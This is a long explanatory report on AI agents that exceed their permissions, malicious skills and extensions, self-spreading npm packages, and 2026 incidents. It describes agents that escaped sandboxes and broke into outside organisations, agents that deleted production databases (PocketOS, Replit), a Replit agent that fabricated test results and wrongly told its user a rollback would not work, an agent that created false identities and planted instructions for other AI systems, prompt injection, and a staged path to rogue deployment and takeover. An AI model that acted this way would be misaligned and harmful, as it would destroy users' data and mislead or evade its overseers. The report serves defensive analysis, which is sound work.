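# AI agents that exceed their permissions, malicious agent extensions and self-spreading packages: what has been observed and what remains hypothetical

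## Agents, permissions, extensions and package registries

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through the many steps of a task on its own. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look after databases. These agents need access keys to other systems, and they usually rely on add-ons and software components that strangers wrote. An agent may use a key for something nobody allowed, and an add-on or component may bring hostile instructions or code onto the machine that installs it. Incidents of each kind occurred in 2025 and 2026. SC Media, summarising a roundup of cases disclosed in the third quarter of 2026, listed agents that got out of their test environments and malware that spread through software packages.

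The security non-profit OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Prompt injection, the use of planted text to steer a model, stayed in the top two.

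### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. A program around the model, called the harness, combines standing rules, a list of available tools and the user's request into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any requested call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns an answer with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

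The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into action. Everything the agent reads, such as a web page, an error message or an email, goes into the same prompt as the user's request and stays there for later steps, at least until the harness condenses a long history to save space. Codex tags items in the prompt with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but the tags guide the model and do not isolate any item from the rest.

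A harness can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended route to other systems or the internet, but the sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and Bolin notes that tools from outside have to enforce their own limits. An agent whose commands run inside the sandbox can therefore still reach outside systems through an added tool.

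### Technical access and the authorisation boundary

A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that gives its holder access to a system. Agents get credentials in several ways. A user can log in to a service and let it issue the agent a token to act on the user's behalf. A company can create a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Tools that run on the user's computer often use whatever keys are already in its settings. Model Context Protocol (2025), the specification of a widely used standard for connecting tools to agents, directs such local tools to do this and makes its own authorisation scheme optional. A revision in July 2026 changed parts of that scheme. Model Context Protocol (2026), written by the standard's maintainers, reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation.

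An agent's technical access, meaning what its credentials and connections let it do, can extend beyond its authorisation boundary, the limit of what the responsible person or organisation has allowed. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete old records from its test system, but the database key the agent was given months earlier also opens the live system, which holds customers' records. If the agent finds nothing to delete in the test system and deletes old records from the live one instead, it has crossed its authorisation boundary, even though the database checked the key and the key was valid.

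Nobody in this example told the agent to leave the live system alone, but that limit was implicit in the task, and a human colleague would have understood it. Many real boundaries are also unwritten, so people can later disagree about whether an agent broke a rule or its owner never set one.

The traditional remedy is least privilege: give each user or program only the access its task requires. In the example that would mean a second key that opens only the test system. It is harder to apply when nobody knows in advance what the task requires. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action,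 and how to tie that action back to the human who approved it. These were questions to industry, and they remain open. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, offers a summary of the replies and still solicits comments. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's current name for AI.)

### Skills, MCP servers and editor plug-ins

An extension is an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. The three most important types differ in how they act on the agent and its machine.

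Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder with a file of written instructions, to which the author can add scripts and reference material. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. The agent reads the full instructions only when a task seems to call for them. It can also run a bundled script without reading it, which saves space in the prompt but may run code that neither the user nor the model has read. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill could direct its model, Claude, to send data out or take unintended actions. It advises users to install skills only from sources they trust and to audit any others. The format has been an open standard since December 2025, so a skill written for one company's agent can work in another's.

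An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. One server might give access to a calendar, another to a company's database. Some run on the user's machine and others across the internet. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and requires that users explicitly consent to and understand every operation. That is difficult when an agent makes hundreds of calls in one go. Bolin also mentions that a server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, so the agent may later call tools that the user did not review at installation.

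Editor plug-ins, which are older than agents, run inside the programs developers use to write code, as many coding agents now do. According to *Extension runtime security*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's widely used editor VS Code, a plug-in has the same permissions as the editor itself, so it can read and write files, use the network and start other programs. Microsoft scans every new version in its marketplace for malware and runs it in a closed environment to watch its behaviour. Once staff have confirmed a report against a plug-in, Microsoft removes it from users' machines. Users have to confirm that they trust a new publisher. If the plug-in depends on others, this also extends trust to their publishers.

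A malware scanner looks for bad code. A skill may contain none, because a sentence can be enough.

### Why text can act as an instruction

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022. It means text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The model may follow that line as a command, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

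David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects, say, a surname. Databases distinguish commands from data, so programmers could fix SQL injection by sending the two separately. A language model has no such distinction, because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour its owner's instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter suspicious phrases. These measures make a successful attack less likely but don't create a boundary between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own on their behalf, and he thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt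 injection.

This argument is based on how current models work and does not prove that the same will be true of all future ones. Its practical advice holds either way, which is to assume that some injections will succeed and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do when that happens. A simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista is that while a model reads text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not use. Many jobs people want agents to do, such as answering that email and updating the customer database, require breaking this rule.

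*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, document or message for someone else's agent to read, so a single page can affect everyone whose agent retrieves it. Planted text does not always work, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. But the paper points out that the attacker has no refusal to overcome if the action is one the model would normally take. For a coding agent, such actions include deleting a table or installing a package.

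In a staged demonstration, *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket*, Migdal (2026) asked a coding agent to carry out a fix described in a work ticket. The agent loaded a small skill for handling tickets, followed an instruction in it and deleted a table of insurance claims. It already had valid credentials for the database. Migdal notes that such credentials usually belong to a service account, which works the same way whether the caller is a human, a script or a model following a skill file. Migdal wrote the piece for a vendor that recommends its own kind of product as the solution. The piece describes one demonstration and gives no failure rate, so it shows that this sequence can happen but not how often a well-configured agent would follow such an instruction.

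### How installing a package can run its author's code

Little software is written from scratch. A developer lists the packages a program depends on, and an installer downloads them from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Those packages depend on other packages, which the installer also downloads. A developer who lists a dozen packages can end up with hundreds, most of them by authors the developer has never heard of.

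Some packages come with an install script, a small program that runs during installation, for example to build a part for the particular machine. It runs with the installing user's access, so a hostile script can search the computer for keys and send them away before anyone has used the package. For years npm ran these scripts automatically, including those of indirect dependencies. GitHub, which operates npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Version 12 of the npm installer reversed the default in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that dependencies' scripts now run only if the project explicitly allows them. This closes the fastest route for an attack, but it doesn't protect people who stay on older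 versions, and a package's ordinary code still runs once a program starts to use it.

Packages are often installed with no person present. A build pipeline, for example, automatically fetches components, then tests, assembles and publishes software. To publish, it needs a credential, often a publishing token, which lets its holder release new versions of a package. If the pipeline installs a malicious package, that package's code may run where it can read the token. Whoever takes the token can release a tampered version of the victim's package, which is then installed by the people and pipelines that depend on it. Malware that repeats this cycle without a person directing each step is called a worm.

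Two-factor authentication works well for people but poorly for automated pipelines, because it asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) made the check the default for new tokens that can publish and limited them to 90 days, but kept an option for pipelines to bypass the check. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), until the summer of 2026 a thief with a leaked bypass token could, besides publishing, take over the account, create new tokens and add a maintainer, so cancelling the stolen token might not have ended the intrusion. Those actions now need a live two-factor check. Bypass tokens can still publish directly, but GitHub expects to end that around January 2027.

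One replacement is trusted publishing, in which the registry authenticates the pipeline itself, so there is no long-lived token to steal. The other is staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a person approves it. GitHub's automatic updater, Dependabot, also now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing an ordinary update, in the hope that somebody will notice a malicious release first.

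Coding agents routinely install packages, and some run in pipelines that hold credentials for publishing them.

### The six links of a full chained attack

The most serious scenario joins a straying agent to a worm. In a full chained attack, an agent crosses its authorisation boundary, gains credentials and releases an extension or package that makes further agents or pipelines spread it again, faster than defenders stop it. It has six links:

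1. Crossing the boundary: an agent acts outside what the responsible person or organisation allowed. The cause may be its own error, its pursuit of the task or planted text.
2. Gaining credentials: the agent obtains keys or tokens that nobody gave it for the task.
3. Release: the agent publishes a harmful extension or package where others can get it.
4. Installation by others: people, agents or pipelines outside the agent's own environment install it.
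5. Onward spread: the installed copy causes its new host to release further copies, with no person directing each step.
6. Survival: the copies spread faster than defenders can withdraw releases, cancel stolen credentials and clean machines.

The fifth link distinguishes a worm from a single bad release. If a thousand machines install a harmful package and it spreads no further, it has reached only the fourth link.

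Other authors divide such attacks differently. Brodt and colleagues use seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on the attacker's objective. They offer these as an aid to thinking and accept that attackers skip or merge them. Their sequence begins with a hostile prompt, so it doesn't cover an agent that exceeds its permissions without an attacker. GitHub describes package attacks as moving from an initial compromise through stolen credentials to propagation, which is close to links two to five. But these attacks start from a maintainer's account or a flaw in a pipeline and don't require an agent.

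### Four grades of evidence

Claims about these links rest on very different kinds of evidence. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In September 2025 it began labelling each technique in the catalogue by the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

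Those levels suit a catalogue of attackers' methods, but not an agent that causes damage with no attacker behind it or one that breaks into a real company during a test. Four grades cover attackers' methods and both of these cases.

| Evidence grade | What qualifies | Nearest level at MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in everyday use | It happened in ordinary work or in a real attack | Realized, if there was an attacker |
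| Seen in a test that reached real systems | An agent under test affected live systems outside the test | None |
| Shown in a laboratory | Researchers produced it under controlled conditions | Feasible or demonstrated |
| Argued only | Someone has given reasons to expect it, but nobody has produced it | None |

Migdal's deleted table belongs in the third row. The grades record where something happened, not how much harm it did, so a trivial mishap in real use ranks above an alarming laboratory result. Each grade also applies to only one link. If an agent gains credentials in one incident and a package spreads by itself in an unrelated one, both links get the highest grade, but the step from the first to the second still needs its own evidence.

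## Three readings of the incidents

Most of the public argument concerns tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sandbox during a test of their hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an agent that had tried, during a test, to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Meanwhile, criminals were planting malicious agent extensions and releasing self-spreading packages.

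Most people accept these facts but disagree about what failed, and therefore about what to fix. Some blame the test environments, which had the kinds of holes security teams have always had to close. Others blame the models, which carried on when they should have stopped. A third group worries more about people who deliberately use agents, extensions and registries to attack others. These views can overlap. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the environment, but by September it also blamed its models.

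### Ordinary security failures

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment means that a model's goals and conduct match what its developers intend.) The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the live internet because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the secret they had to find. Test environments often include realistic details, so a target that looked real could still have been simulated. The models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and services that required no login. The paper did fault one model for going to great lengths to publish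 a malicious package, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

Many security professionals saw the Hugging Face case as a familiar kind of attack carried out faster. Kjoelen (2026), Barracuda's security chief, found the usual causes of vulnerable software, stolen credentials and permissive access, and thought that only the speed had changed. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also found nothing new in the techniques except their speed and scale. Sophos wrote of human and AI attackers that "the controls that stop one stop the other". This conclusion may still be right, but all three companies sell such controls and so have an interest in it.

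The word "only" may understate the importance of speed. SANS, a security training organisation, said that the uncomfortable part of the Hugging Face debrief was "how ordinary it was", but it also estimates that AI attackers gain privileges and move through networks about 47 times as fast as human ones. At that rate, an AI attacker would need about 20 minutes to do what takes a human two eight-hour days. A defence that relies on somebody reading an alert the next morning could fail even if it is otherwise sound.

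Others who hold this view blame the laboratories. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". Rafe Pilling of Sophos said in the same article that such a test should run on machines with no internet connection. Dawn Song, a developer of ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks OpenAI was using, said her team meant it to run in isolated sandboxes with tightly restricted network access. According to a ZDNET article that SoylentNews reposted, ExploitGym essentially comes with its own sandbox, but companies can substitute another. Security leaders who spoke to Axios for *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) had seen agents leave test environments before, but were surprised that the laboratories lacked the controls to notice it as it happened.

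If these people are right, break-ins should depend more on how well the environment is built than on which model is used, and they should stop where the environment is actually isolated. Anthropic's July remedies fit that expectation: check every route to the internet before a test, watch the logs in real time, hold test environments to the same standard as other systems, and tell the model which systems are in scope. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds less obvious routes to check, such as the lookups that turn website names into addresses and the diagnostic data that software sends back to its developer. An agent at work needs some connections to be useful, so the equivalent remedy is least privilege, which means giving it only the access its task requires.

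The escape at OpenAI is a harder case for this view than the ones at Anthropic, because Claude used a path that people had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software. James Shires and Max Smeets, two security researchers quoted by Adaptive Security, wrote that a sandbox "is not meaningfully isolated just because its designers intended it to be". One can read that as a call for better sandboxes, or as a reason to doubt that sandboxes will be enough against agents that keep looking for gaps.

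ITPro's opinion piece *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* takes the argument furthest, claiming that AI agents have no agency because AI can act only within the parameters people set. If "parameters" means technical access, this premise is true but doesn't show that agents lack agency, since a burglar can also enter only a house that has some way in. If it means what the agents were authorised to do, the premise is false, because OpenAI's agents had instructions to use one particular vulnerability in one target and attacked another company instead.

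### Failures of conduct

In September 2026, Anthropic revised its July account and withdrew much of it. Anthropic had relied on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the real internet as a simulation, and now says it should not have used that reasoning to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. After a fuller analysis, it identified two faults, which it called "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

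Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it argues that every layer of defence fails sometimes, and that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". It also says that the models stuck to the exercises they had been given, did not work with other agents and did not hide what they had done. It considers the behaviour seen in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

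The evidence from OpenAI is stronger on this point because its agents had a written limit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the Hugging Face case on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They found that agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but rarely held back. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes one pattern at both companies, in which a model carries on "past the point at which its own reasoning had flagged a problem".

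The security writer Bruce Schneier only partly fits this camp. He calls what the agents do "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* discusses the AISI case, in which the institute published the exact prompt. Having read it, Schneier thinks the models "didn't break any rules—they found loopholes in the rules". If so, a model trained to obey rules more strictly might have done the same. Yet a human contestant in a hacking exercise would hardly need a written rule against inventing false identities to deceive a stranger. On Schneier's account, the models followed the wording of the rules but missed their purpose, like the agent in the earlier database example. People could write better rules, but they can't list every exclusion in advance, so much would still depend on how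 well the model understands what they meant.

Those who blame the agents' conduct expect better security controls to help only until more capable agents find the gaps in them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. Those who blame conduct would also expect different models to behave differently in the same flawed environment, and to behave worst when given impossible tasks.

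Their remedies begin in training. Anthropic has added pre-release tests for these faults and is fixing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour. METR wants independent investigators to trace such incidents to their root causes. According to The Decoder, this would include searching the training data for similar episodes and, in the most thorough investigations, removing parts of it to see whether the behaviour changes. Wijk and colleagues could do none of this at OpenAI, because the agreed scope excluded the origins of the behaviour in training and the effectiveness of safeguards. Their report is therefore much stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for any particular remedy.

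Some people want more time before anyone builds stronger models. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, as writing that "no lab has a robust solution". Perez therefore supports efforts to slow frontier development.

### Cotra's estimate

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, gave the starkest judgement. Writing in a personal capacity on her Substack in late August 2026, she said the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with a takeover of the AI company.

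Cotra's figure describes a distance, not a probability. She measured it from the misbehaviour known six months earlier, when a typical case was a single agent that edited a test so that its own work would pass. Since then, she saw a jump in the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and length of their unwanted projects, and their deceptiveness. Another such jump, she argues, could motivate agents to keep a hidden and lasting presence inside the company, which she calls a rogue deployment. She thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. This forecast covers the rogue deployment, not the takeover. After a rogue deployment, the agents could draw in newer models, weaken the systems meant to catch them and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. They would gain hard power last, once governments and armies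 also depended on AI.

Only the beginning of this path has been observed, in a test that reached real systems. The later steps rest on argument alone. Cotra offers "50%" as a feeling, and no scale exists to measure it. Deceptiveness looks like the weakest of her four dimensions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked hard to fool an automated scorer but seldom reasoned about hiding from people. Cotra grants that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but replies that they could easily have done so if they had been trying to fool humans.

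Some evidence from after the period Cotra was allowed to examine also supports her. Platformer cites OpenAI's report that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers a lasting rogue deployment consistent with what is public, though he doubts that it happened. Such access makes Cotra's next step easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that any agent had a goal of staying.

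### People who use agents, extensions and registries to attack

In the test cases, nobody outside the laboratories was trying to cause harm, whereas spies and criminals are trying to and can choose their targets. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on the summer's incidents, finds little in them that was new and cites an earlier case. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. This was a real attack, so it belongs in the highest evidence grade, unlike the laboratory escapes.

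Frank Teruel, chief operating officer of the security company Arkose Labs, told Axios for *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that hackers would probably spend the following months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and quicker, rather than inventing new ones. A laboratory can put filters in front of its own models, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind. They have no such filters, and "the copies already downloaded never will". Kaspersky reports that researchers consider existing open models good enough for real attacks with little human oversight. This is a serious difficulty for the other two camps, because sealing test environments and making Claude better behaved don't affect a model that a criminal runs on their own computer.

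An attacker may not need to run a model, because a poisoned skill uses the victim's agent and a package worm doesn't need an agent. Both reach people during ordinary work.

On this view, attacks will become more frequent and faster before new kinds appear, and attackers will get in mainly through the shared stores of skills, plug-ins and packages. The natural remedies are to check what those stores offer, wait before installing new releases, use short-lived tokens or none at all, and patch faster. Better-behaved models would help only against attacks that need an agent's cooperation.

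Figures from the security company Cyera are evidence against the idea that agents are dangerous mainly when an attacker is involved. More than half of the verified cases of damage by agents involved no outside attacker, according to a summary in the newsletter mrdecentralize (2026). This summary is second-hand, and a count of cases doesn't show which did the most harm. The figures also cover only damage by agents, so they can't be used to judge worms that spread without one.

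A badly behaved agent can also be hard to distinguish from an attacker. The agent in AISI's test created false identities, pressed a real maintainer to accept its code and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. It made no practical difference to the maintainer whether a criminal had sent the agent. Sophos is confident in familiar controls, but it describes a model devising an attack through a package registry on its own as "the new part" of the Anthropic cases.

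### Five questions on which the readings part

1. Do breaches occur with normal safeguards on? Anthropic and OpenAI switched off their misuse filters for the tests, in order to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have stopped the behaviour. If that is right, the test incidents are weak evidence about the risk to ordinary users. But a filter that looks for hacking may not notice an agent that uses a valid key to delete the wrong database.

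2. Did isolation fail, or conduct? In Anthropic's cases both did, and either a closed network or a more careful model would have prevented the harm. It is more useful to ask what happens when one stays the same and the other changes. When Anthropic rebuilt one flawed test as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Conduct evidently matters, but a rate of 30% is no reason to leave the network open.

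3. Does an agent's judgement matter to the spread of malware? An install script runs whether or not the agent that installed the package had good intentions. A malicious skill written in plain sentences may work only if the agent goes along with it. The more that real malware resembles the install script, the less anyone can expect from training models to behave better.

4. Is the public record a fair sample? Laboratories decide what to search for and how much to publish, and Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. Criminals report nothing, and security companies have reason to publicise the threats that their products address. Depending on which of these gaps is largest, any of the three camps could be drawing on an unrepresentative set of cases.

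5. Has anyone joined the links of a full chained attack? In one of Anthropic's tests a model crossed its boundary, published a malicious package that 15 outside systems ran, and used credentials stolen from one of them. Anthropic's July account mentions no further copies. Package worms do make further copies, but without a straying agent. Those who blame ordinary security would expect expiring tokens and blocked scripts to break a joined chain as well. Those who blame conduct fear that a persistent agent would improvise its way around such obstacles, and those who worry about attackers think that a person could simply supply whichever link the agent lacked.

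## Agents that exceeded their permissions in everyday work

Agents have exceeded their permissions in ordinary work with commercial products, with no attacker involved and no instruction to hack anything. The best-documented case is a database deletion in April 2026. Agents have committed more serious violations in hacking tests with their misuse filters switched off.

Nobody has measured how often agents exceed their permissions in everyday work. The public evidence consists of individual cases, METR's catalogue of 44 incidents, and a report from Anthropic about its own models.

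### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms and other rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, but the cloud provider, Railway, later gave the same outline. According to daily.dev's summary of Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent used a stored token to wipe the database.

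The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where changes are tested before they go live. When a credential mismatch blocked it, it set out, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.

The agent needed a token for that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway offered no way to limit a token to certain operations or to the test environment, so in practice every token gave full access.

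The agent then sent a single deletion request. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. The recent backups were gone too, because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself. Railway's documentation mentioned this, although Crane complains that the warning was buried. The newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

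On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Several reports describe a 30-hour outage, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary. But Crane gave 30 hours as the time Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored the old backup, and its customers were working again with three months of records missing.

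Tom's Hardware reported that Railway eventually recovered the data, and the permanent loss was therefore much smaller than the first headlines suggested. But Railway's API had no undo function at the time, so PocketOS had to wait without knowing whether Railway's engineers could restore the data.

At each step the agent might have lacked permission, technical access or neither:

| Step | What the agent lacked | Reason |
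|---|---|---|
| Continuing the task in the test environment | Access | It was supposed to do this work, but its credential did not fit |
| Reading an unrelated file that held a token | Probably neither | Coding agents routinely read files, and Crane mentions no rule against it |
| Using the token to delete a volume | Permission | The token worked, but PocketOS had created it for web domains and nobody had asked for a deletion |
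| Destroying the backups | Permission | The same request removed them, with no further check |

The agent lacked access at first and found it elsewhere. It exceeded its permissions and obtained a credential that nobody had given it for the task, which are the first two links of a full chained attack. Both links get the highest evidence grade, "seen in everyday use". The agent did not publish anything, and nothing spread.

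It is less clear how explicitly PocketOS had forbidden the deletion. The agent was working under a written rule never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to delete storage at a cloud provider. The request obviously violated the rule's purpose, though, since deleting a company's database is far more destructive than anything the rule listed. Schneier saw a similar gap between wording and purpose in the hacking tests.

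### The earlier case at Replit

The instructions were less ambiguous in a July 2025 case, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

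The AI Incident Database's record for *SaaStr* adds that Lemkin had reportedly told the agent repeatedly not to make changes, and that the agent also fabricated test results and data. The agent could already change the live database, although it had not been given permission to do so, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it had to search for a key.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. If he had believed it, he might have lost the data permanently. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried to restore the database anyway and got it back. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback function that covers database changes.

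These cases have much in common with ordinary accidents, since people were deleting the wrong database long before agents existed. They are unusual because the Replit agent had been told not to change anything, and the agent in the PocketOS case went looking for a key.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Both agents admitted fault when their users questioned them. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had been given and wrote that it had violated all of them. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing", and its confession became the best-known part of the story.

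Parts of the agent's account can be checked. Server logs can show which request it sent and which token it used. Crane compared the rules the agent quoted with Cursor's published wording and PocketOS's project rules, and found them consistent. The agent gave as its reason a guess that the deletion would affect only the test environment, but nothing Crane published shows whether the model considered this before it acted.

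The later statement can't settle what caused the deletion, because a model writes each reply from the text in its prompt. When Crane asked for an explanation, that text would normally have included the rules, a record of the deletion and the upset owner's question. A model is likely to answer such a prompt with an apology that goes through the rules one by one, whatever caused the deletion. Another model, given the same transcript, could have written a similar confession without having deleted anything.

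Agents' accounts of their own behavior can be unreliable even on simple facts. Replit's agent said a rollback would not work, and Lemkin disproved this by trying one. There is no similar test for what an agent says about its motives.

This affects how one judges the PocketOS case, because both the harshest and the mildest interpretations rely on the confession. The agent made a careless mistake if it really thought it was deleting a test volume, but its action was much worse if it realised the volume might be live and went ahead anyway. The statement that it "violated every principle" sounds like an admission of deliberate disobedience, but it may only mean that a model can recognise the conflict when shown the rules next to the deletion.

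The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot. The OECD's summary still states as fact that the agent misinterpreted its task.

The text a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because nobody has yet asked it to explain the action. This text is especially useful alongside a log of the model's tool calls. It is still far from conclusive, as Anthropic found when it had to revise its July account.

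### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides a broader sample than the two deletions, with 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR first compiled the catalogue for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which The Decoder says drew on internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR collected these 44 cases from three sources. Eighteen come from its own tests of what models can do. Another 24 come from public documents that METR had an AI agent search. Of those, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes with each new model, and three are from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in the assessment supplied the remaining two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

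METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened during real use, so those belong in the highest evidence grade. Its own 18 cases happened in tests and do not qualify. Citing "44 incidents" as a count of what agents have done at work therefore greatly overstates the number.

The incidents include escapes from sandboxes, agents that gave themselves extra privileges, fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks. METR scores each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down.

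Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

That is more reassuring about secrecy than about damage. Monitoring would certainly have caught the PocketOS deletion, but the deletion was complete after nine seconds. Preventing it would have required a check that held the request before Railway carried it out.

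METR also marks the incidents whose severity came close to what an agent would need for a minimal rogue deployment, which is the kind of hidden presence Cotra worries about inside a company. It thought agents had shown nothing close to the ability to keep such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. The assessment covered February and March 2026, before the summer incidents that led Cotra to her more alarming view.

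The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but included only those that looked most interesting in a quick review. The large number of incidents from Anthropic doesn't show that Claude misbehaves more than other models, since a company that publishes more detail will supply more cases. Claude Opus 4.7 also did some of the scoring, placing each incident within its tier, and seven of the incidents were its own. METR also says that companies may have missed or withheld far more severe cases.

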